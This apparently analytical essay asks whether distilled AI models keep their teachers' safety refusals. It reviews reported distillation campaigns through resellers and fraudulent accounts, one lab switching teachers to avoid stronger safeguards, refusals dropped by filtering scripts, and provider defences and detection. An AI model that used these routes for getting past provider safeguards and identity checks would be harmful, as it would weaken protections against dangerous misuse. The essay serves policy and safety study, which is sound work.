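Testers also need to keep the provider's filter out of the comparison. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) set out to compare K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the filter on, against the released weights on another company's servers, without the filter. The design is sensible, but the Moonshot version also wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the other version did not. A difference between them could come from the filter or the reasoning, so the audit would need a third version with reasoning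 but no filter.

The language of a refusal can narrow down its source. CAISI found that K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored DeepSeek model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese censorship is unlikely to have come from an American teacher model, and more plausibly came from Moonshot's own training or the Chinese text in its data. The model's openness in English is less informative, because it could have come from an American teacher or from Moonshot censoring only the Chinese answers.

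### Distinctive wording and shared mistakes

Refusals sometimes contain odd phrases that point to their origin. When Zhou and colleagues asked R1, as a harmless joke, why purple carrots should not be given visas to enter the United States, its reply began by stating that the People's Republic of China "consistently advocates for the principle of equality". That statement has no function in an answer about carrots, so by Graebner's criterion of form it would be good evidence of a connection between the two models if another company's model produced it too.

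How much a phrase should count depends on how common it is elsewhere. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{trained on this teacher})}{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{not trained on it})}$$

Suppose a tester expects to find the phrase in 20% of models trained on the teacher's outputs and in 0.5% of other models. Finding it then multiplies by 40 the odds that a model was trained on those outputs. If the teacher's answers have spread across the web and 5% of other models now use the phrase too, finding it multiplies the odds by only 4. Finding the phrase in fifty of a model's refusals is little more evidence than finding it in one refusal, because a single learned template could have produced them all.

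Unnecessary refusals may be better evidence than wording, since no developer wants them. Zhou and colleagues gave their models 250 harmless prompts of ten kinds. The distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama did worst on questions about the private lives of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's criminal record, and so did the original Llama. R1, the teacher, did worst on questions about discrimination against nonsense groups. This suggests the student kept the original Llama's weakness rather than picking up R1's. But two of the other models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, also did worst on the questions about fictional characters. With only about 25 prompts of each kind, a few answers could also change which kind a model did worst on.

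Matching phrases can at most show that a model learned from a teacher's text, directly or through the web, not that the teacher's safeguard survived. A student might copy the opening of a refusal and then answer the question anyway. The absence of matching phrases proves little, since a developer can easily rewrite them, as Naseh and colleagues did with R1's stock statements about Taiwan.

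## Reported cases of copying through proxies and resold outputs

American laboratories and agencies accuse Moonshot and several other Chinese companies of copying US models on a far larger scale than in any experiment. The accusers have published very little about how safely the resulting models behave, focusing instead on how the companies obtained the outputs, often through resellers. Most of the figures come from Anthropic. The think tank SCSP cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such counts are a provider's allegations and have not been independently verified.

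### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

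A longer report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed on 10 September and named seven laboratories. The table gives the number of exchanges in each report:

| Laboratory | February | September | How it got Claude's outputs, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | Two pools of fraudulent accounts |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Resellers, partly by forwarding its own customers' requests |
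| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | Resellers, and later a reselling business of its own |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Resellers, partly by forwarding its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Fraudulent accounts |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Resellers, with its own customers' saved sessions as prompts |
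| SenseTime | – | No figure | Conversations bought from data vendors |

The figures in the table cover different periods, so they should not be read as a ranking. In June, Anthropic had also attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. Those dates overlap with Alibaba's period in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

### Censored answers written by Claude

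Most of the campaigns targeted Claude's programming, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude write what Anthropic calls "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Anthropic inferred this from the requests and has not shown that any released model learned from the answers.

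If the inference is right, DeepSeek used Claude to give its own model a restriction that Claude did not have. A tester who found Claude's phrasing in a DeepSeek model's evasive answer about a dissident could correctly conclude that Claude had written the training data, but would be wrong to conclude that Claude avoids the subject. The same method would work for safety if a laboratory asked Claude for a thousand well-written refusals of weapons requests and trained a model on them, but Anthropic does not describe any laboratory doing this.

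### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's longer report, the NSA, CISA and FBI said six companies had been copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies say that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government is probably aware of the copying. Anthropic's list includes all six except StepFun. If the agencies relied partly on Anthropic's data, this overlap is weaker confirmation than it would be if the lists were independent.

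The agencies recommend that US companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share information with one another and with cloud services. Altering answers is the idea behind antidistillation sampling, but a copier can undo much of the damage with further training. If a reseller uses one account to carry requests from both a laboratory and ordinary customers, the ordinary customers will get the altered answers too.

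Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and every model on the list except some GPT-4 variants came out later. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the period the agencies give.

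The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek issued during 2025, and been careless about the end date. But they also say that the campaign produced data for the R1 of early 2025, and most of their list cannot support that claim.

The entry for Moonshot also has problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI licensed for this kind of use. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. In its account of Moonshot, the forwarded requests went mostly to Claude Opus models. Fable came out in June and K3 in July, which would have left little time to train K3 on Fable's outputs. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish, but it is not yet established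 that K3 was distilled from Fable.

### Relays hidden from the customer

The agencies' "transfer stations" are relays, and there are many of them. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. Many of their customers may just want a good chatbot. As SCSP points out, a relay's presence does not prove that everyone using it is distilling.

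Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showed the answers to people who thought they were using Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests from selected customers who were using certain programming tools.

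Claude was answering those requests, so its refusals and filters applied to them without Kimi's customers knowing. Safety testers who measured Kimi's refusal rate through Moonshot's own service during those ten days might have measured Claude's instead. They can avoid this by running the downloaded weights themselves.

Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer do much worse, because a reseller's relay conceals who is asking. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's biology filter did not block the work, which had legitimate medical uses. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that providers cannot rely on a filter to judge intent in such research and need to know who the customer is.

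### The trade in stored conversations

SenseTime's case is the closest to indirect diffusion. According to Anthropic, third-party apps and routing services logged users' conversations with Claude and sold them, and SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. It could train on these without querying Claude. SenseTime still had some contact with the teacher model, because it also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

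MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not MiniMax's own or any other Chinese models. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax created the service to harvest conversations, but the evidence is circumstantial. A reseller might offer only American models because customers in China can easily get Chinese ones elsewhere, and a company hiding its owner has reason not to advertise the owner's products.

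A provider cannot recall conversations that a vendor has already sold. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) likewise considers copying from purchased conversations harder to stop than direct copying.

Purchased conversations could still contain more of the teacher's refusals than those collected in a planned campaign. A laboratory that wants programming skill sends programming questions, while the public asks about all sorts of things, including some Claude won't help with. If one request in 1,000 led to a refusal, a file of 300,000 conversations would contain 300 refusals. Naseh and colleagues needed only ten examples to pass on DeepSeek's avoidance of questions about Taiwan, but those examples made up 1% of their data, whereas the 300 refusals would make up 0.1%.

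Both the vendor and the buyer affect whether the refusals reach the student model. A vendor whose customers want useful answers may delete refusals before the sale, and the buyer would have no way to tell. The buyer might then train a less cautious model without choosing to.

### Two teachers for one student

Anthropic describes no cases of the successive distillation that CNAS expects among Chinese developers. In all the reported cases, the outputs came directly from Claude or another American model.

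Anthropic says that Zhipu, in a project to improve its model's hacking skills, built exercises from public records of software flaws, collected another American laboratory's answers to them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those answers. If Zhipu kept the answers that Claude rated highly, Claude influenced Zhipu's model without writing any of its training text. Searching for Claude's phrases in the finished model would not detect that influence.

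### What intermediaries remove from the record

A complete record of a training example would show who asked the question, which model answered, what standing instructions it had, and whether a filter intervened. Each intermediary can remove some of this information. The agencies say some third-party services automatically obscure information about the user, and CyberInsider's summary of the advisory mentions automated "metadata sanitization". Someone who buys the conversations later may receive only the text.

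The text of a resold conversation can be misleading about its source. A conversation sold as Fable's may contain an answer from its weaker stand-in, Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who wanted to preserve the teacher's caution might be unable to tell the model's own refusals from notices a filter inserted.

The record can also be wrong from the start, because Moonshot's customers would have saved Claude's answers under Kimi's name. If one of them published a collection of "Kimi" conversations, another developer who meant to respect Anthropic's terms could train on it and unknowingly produce a student of Claude. Researchers who later tried to explain that student's refusals would compare it with Kimi instead of Claude.

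### Whether the volumes are large

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, responded to the February figures. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough only for a small experiment and expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He took the figures for Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the two laboratories had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3.

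Even so, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' success. Turning another model's answers into useful training data is a research problem, and training on some models' answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts.

The September figures weaken Lambert's argument about DeepSeek in particular. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times its February total. By Lambert's method, they would amount to 120 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion.

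Those totals probably overstate the amount of training data. Programming agents often resend the whole history of a task with each request, so the same text can be counted many times. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. The agencies give only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". This suggests far fewer tokens per exchange than Lambert assumed, but the wording is too vague to calculate a figure.

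The number of exchanges also matters less for teaching a model habits than for improving its abilities. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have been too few to improve a large model's programming noticeably, but even a small share of them could have taught the model to avoid a few political subjects. A similarly small number could teach a model to refuse requests, if a laboratory wanted it to.

### Responses from China

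None of the three laboratories had responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The day after the September advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological efforts and to open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations. The reply, as reported by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), did not address any particular company's accounts or traffic. Later that month, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

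China's internet regulator began to investigate DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the accused companies. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the regulator was concerned about sensitive user data reaching an American company. Anthropic had described conversations that included Chinese police and military surveillance work. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven laboratories before focusing on these two. As of 22 September, it had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

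The investigation modestly supports Anthropic's account of the forwarding, because officials with access to the companies' staff thought the claim worth checking. However, they have not announced any findings, and the investigation concerns Chinese data leaving the country, not the copying of Claude or the safety of the copies.

### Enforcement so far

The US government has mostly issued warnings. According to ASIS International, the White House plans to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. TechRadar reports that the State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments. The memo, the diplomatic cable and the advisory impose no penalties, and commentators at Lawfare doubted that the April plan would frighten any Chinese laboratory.

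Some Americans oppose stronger action. According to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he "would do nothing" and suggested that American developers should be able to distil leading models too. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation would be almost impossible while companies sell API access to their best models.

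Providers have taken more direct measures, such as banning accounts and requiring suspicious customers to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would leave between 2 and 19 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges in the September report. The upper figure is still larger than the February total. Anthropic also can't easily count copying it fails to detect, or conversations passed on after a reseller has stored them.

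### Evidence that the copies lack safeguards

Anthropic has worded its claim about safeguards in three ways. In February it wrote that copied models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, in September that safeguards "do not transfer", and in October that laboratories had in practice released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". The October wording covers the finished model, including any safety work the copier did, so a laboratory could make it false by training its own model to refuse harmful requests.

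None of the three statements includes harmful-compliance rates for a copied model, its starting model and Claude. The September report mentions Anthropic research in which distilled models gained dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures or methods. Kaunismaa and colleagues' earlier experiment makes the result plausible, but it concerns the spread of ability, and a student model could gain a dangerous ability and still refuse to use it.

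In the most informative case, Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. If this is right, Fable's filters limited what a copier could learn from Fable but didn't stop Zhipu from looking for the same skills elsewhere. The protection one company's filters give therefore depends partly on its competitors' filters.

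The reported targets also give some support to the claim that refusals do not transfer. Laboratories that mostly ask about programming and reasoning will collect few refusals, so by the coverage argument their student models should learn little of Claude's caution. Anthropic's February warning that copying can leave "many protections stripped out entirely" goes further, because a student model can still have refusals from its starting model or its developer.

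Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals from copying its product. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that the copying strengthens the case for them. The agencies present distillation mainly as a threat to American technological leadership. A safety argument helps both causes by giving people who don't care about Anthropic's profits or American leadership a reason to object. Fortune notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries for training. That may make its complaint less sympathetic, but it doesn't affect whether the traffic figures are right.

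These interests are a reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check. Evidence about safeguards would be fairly easy to provide. Anthropic could give the same harmful requests to Claude and to the open-weight models it believes are copies, and publish the results. This would test the October claim directly, though it would not show how much of any difference came from distillation.

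## How deliberate copying differs from indirect diffusion

The laboratories that Anthropic accuses chose their prompts, hid their identities and kept the answers they wanted. The Europeans who adopted maize without its lime treatment had no such plan. The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is a closer parallel to a planned campaign. Engineers copied it from American aircraft in about two years, and they could study each part and decide whether to reproduce it.

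### The Soviet copy of the B-29

During the Second World War, the United States refused Soviet requests for the B-29, its most advanced bomber. In 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East and a fourth crashed there. The Soviet Union kept them, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to make an exact copy. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* describes how Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, kept another for reference and went on flying the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts.

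Stalin had a practical reason for wanting an exact copy. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) explains, a change to one part would have forced changes to others and thrown production into chaos. The engineers still made substitutions, mostly where Soviet industry could not make the original or already had something suitable:

| Part | What the engineers did | Why |
|---|---|---|
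| Remote control of the gun turrets | Copied it | The pressurised cabin ruled out large openings for guns |
| Guns | Fitted Soviet 23 mm cannon | They hit harder and had a longer range |
| Engines | Used a Soviet design | Soviet factories had long built related American engines under licence |
| Aluminium skin | Used sheets 0.8 to 1.8 mm thick, where the B-29 standard was 1.59 mm | Soviet mills could not produce the American size |
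| Tyres | Bought them in the West as war surplus | Soviet factories could not make them that large |
| A repair patch and the interior paint | Copied them exactly | The engineers feared the secret police |

Leonid Kerber, who worked on the project under Tupolev, told a Smithsonian magazine writer that details like the patch protected the team from being accused of ignoring Stalin's order. Most of what historians know about the engineers' motives comes from Kerber's insider account, written years later.

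The engineers kept some of the safeguards that protected the crew and replaced or weakened others. They kept the de-icing boots, rubber strips that break up ice on the wings, although only one of the four American aircraft had them. Early Tu-4s still suffered failures of the de-icing system. The engineers replaced the device that identifies an aircraft to its own side's radar, because the American version was useless to Soviet gunners. They also accepted lower strength margins than Soviet rules normally required, to avoid more redesign.

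CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that the Soviets copied some of the B-29's flaws, and mentions engine fires. But the Soviet copy, the Tu-4, had a separately designed engine descended from an older American one. The fires more likely came from the two engines' shared ancestry, or from the difficulty of cooling any engine so powerful, than from copying the captured aircraft. Similarly, a tester who finds the same weakness in two AI models could be too quick to conclude that one got it from the other, when it may have come from a common ancestor or from a problem that is hard for any model.

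When Tupolev copied the B-29 to make the Tu-4, he had the whole aircraft, including any safeguards his engineers didn't understand. A distiller has only a model's answers, so copying a B-29 part by part is closer to copying a model's weights. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* draws a related legal distinction between reverse engineers, who take apart a finished product that someone sold, and distillers, who extract something the owner chose not to release.

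### Knowing what the safeguard is for

European cooks who adopted maize left out the lime because nobody could have told them its main benefit, whereas anyone who trains a chatbot knows why it refuses to explain nerve agents. A deliberate copier can therefore drop that refusal, keep it, or write a different one. It can also add a restriction the teacher lacks, as DeepSeek allegedly did when it had Claude write answers that would pass censorship. Blaut's complaint that diffusionists treat recipients as passive applies here, because deliberate copiers choose their own safeguards.

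However, a distiller who knows what a safeguard is for still has less control than Tupolev had. Tupolev could compare a new part with the Boeing original and reject it if they didn't match. A distiller chooses only the training examples, and the result may be surprising, as when o1-mini's cautious answers made student models less safe.

The two kinds of copying also have opposite defaults. Under Stalin's order, the engineers kept whatever they had no permission to change, and needed a general's approval even to use Soviet parachutes. A distillation script that keeps only correct solutions deletes refusals by default, so distillers can lose a safeguard they understand just by overlooking it.

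### Contact through a relay

Diffusion is indirect only if the laboratory training the student model has no direct contact with the teacher. A laboratory that sends its prompts through a reseller is still in direct contact with the teacher, but under a false identity.

A deliberate copier who still has access to the source can repair a loss. Unlike the Sudanese farmer, who had no Mesoamerican cook to consult, a laboratory with a working relay can send the original model a thousand harmful requests and collect its refusals. If the student model lacks those refusals, the likely reason is that the laboratory did not want them or did not bother to collect them.

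Buying conversations is closer to indirect diffusion, because the buyer cannot use them to ask the teacher new questions. But the buyer may have other access to the teacher, as SenseTime allegedly did.

### What the provider can see and change

People who originate a cultural trait seldom see others adopt it. The Americans knew where their missing B-29 bombers were, but even they did not see the Soviets copying them. When three of the copies, called Tu-4s, flew over a Moscow air show in August 1947, Western observers first took them for the captured B-29s. They realised their mistake when a passenger version followed.

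An AI provider is better placed to detect copying because its own servers produce every answer. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could follow the process from data collection to launch. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any customer might want. The copying was evident because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes an earlier detection system, PRADA (2019), that raises an alarm when the distribution of a user's successive queries departs from normal behaviour.

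A provider that suspects copying can refuse to answer or alter its answers. Jiang (2026) tested how well alteration works in *DistillGuard*. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student was trained on the answers after one of nine defences had altered them. Some defences used another model to paraphrase the answers. Others replaced 5% to 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, cut them short, or removed the reasoning and left only the result.

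Most of the defences barely affected the students' scores. Jiang tested each of the nine students on mathematics, programming and conversation, and 26 of the 27 scores stayed within about 7% of the undefended student's. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the student solved 69.4% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than the undefended student's 67.8%. The exception was removing the reasoning, which cut the mathematics score to 31.4% but did not harm programming. Part of that drop may have occurred because a student trained on bare answers could learn to stop writing out its working.

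Jiang's copier was also naive because it used every answer unchanged. A real copier could ask the same question several times and discard answers that disagree. The defences that failed against Jiang's copier would probably do no better against a more careful one, though a student from another model family might react differently.

If a provider withholds the reasoning, customers can't check it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting the reasoning so that a reader still gets the information but a student learns less from it. The method worked on students of up to 32 billion weights. Like antidistillation sampling, it gives the student no refusals.

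The provider loses its advantage once it delivers the answer, because it can't see whether the recipient trains on the text, deletes the refusals or sells it. A watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the choice of words, may later help show where a student model's training data came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the text.

### Whom the terms bind

AI companies commonly attach restrictive terms to their models' outputs, whereas cultural traits normally spread without a contract. Henderson and Lemley (2024) discuss these terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and argue that the companies do not own the outputs, and so cannot claim copyright infringement when someone copies them. Under US law, copyright requires human authorship. A user's creative prompt might qualify for protection, but the right would then belong to the user.

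A provider's contract binds the people who agreed to it. Suppose a customer accepts terms that forbid training a rival model, saves 5,000 answers and sells them to a company that has never had an account. The customer may well have broken the agreement, but the buyer made no promise to the provider. If the buyer arranged the sale in advance to get round the terms, other laws might apply. The provider would find it much harder to take legal action against a student who downloads the same file from a public website three years later.

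CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge* likewise finds that claims beyond breach of contract are difficult. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers trade secret law also a poor fit, because anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. He thinks a claim under the US law against computer fraud is more likely to succeed. Breaking the terms of service generally does not violate that law, but returning under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might. Such a claim would cover the operator of a relay and perhaps the laboratory behind it, but not someone who merely found the outputs later.

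### Developers who do not know what they have copied

The comparison with cultural diffusion still works for this last group. A small company might download 50,000 programming answers from a public website to improve a coding assistant. The file does not name the model that wrote them, and somebody removed every refusal two years earlier without leaving a note. The company has never dealt with the teacher's provider or accepted any of its terms, and, much like a farmer with a sack of seed maize, it has no way to notice that anything is missing.

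A developer several steps down a chain of distillation is in a similar position, and such chains may be common. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Someone who distils a properly licensed open-weight model could therefore be copying a model that was itself distilled from another company's, without knowing it.

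Deliberate copying can turn into indirect diffusion at the next step, as it did with the Tu-4. In 1953 the Soviet Union gave ten of the bombers to China, whose air force thus received an American design with Soviet changes built in. A Chinese engineer with only those aircraft to examine would have struggled to tell which safety features came from Boeing and which Tupolev's team had altered. Similarly, an AI laboratory may delete refusals for reasons it fully understands and then release its student model. The next developer then inherits a model that lacks those refusals, without knowing why they were removed.

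### Whether intent matters

One view is that regulators should test the finished student model and ignore how it was made. A model that explains how to attack a hospital's computers is equally dangerous whether its developer deleted the refusals or never knew they existed. Intent is also hard to prove, because the training file may be the same in both cases.

This is right as a way of judging how dangerous a model is, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy, which has to influence whoever trains the student model. The company with the coding assistant probably wants a safe product and lacks information. A label on the file stating which model wrote the answers and whether anyone had removed refusals would help. So would a free collection of clear, consistent refusals to mix into the data. If providers published the means to detect their watermarks, an honest developer could also check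 where unlabelled text came from.

A deliberate copier would not use the same help as intended. They could use the labels to find and delete refusals, ignore the free collection, and skip unlearning before distillation. That leaves safeguards that work without the copier's consent, such as identity checks and filters that block the most dangerous answers before anyone can collect them.

Filters support part of the objection, because an answer the provider never sends cannot end up in any data set, stolen or innocent. The provider therefore does not need to know anyone's intent. But filters turn away customers with good reasons to ask, so providers can use them only for a few dangerous subjects. On other subjects, the student model's safety depends on what its developer does.

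Penalties depend even more on intent. The Center for Data Innovation reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill to use export controls and sanctions against foreign actors who systematically copy American models. It warns that badly drafted measures could also catch ordinary academic testing. The threat of sanctions may deter a laboratory from opening thousands of false accounts, but it can't deter a developer who doesn't know where a file came from. It might also discourage that developer from publishing the details that would let others trace the file. Sokhansanj would aim enforcement at fraudulent access and wants CAISI to study, before Congress goes further, whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them.

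Many developers will fall between these cases, knowing that refusals matter but never checking whether their student model has them. A tester doesn't need to establish a developer's motives before showing them how often the student complies with harmful requests compared with its starting model, and offering the missing refusals as training data. A developer who was merely unaware has good reason to accept. If the next version is no safer, more information is unlikely to help.
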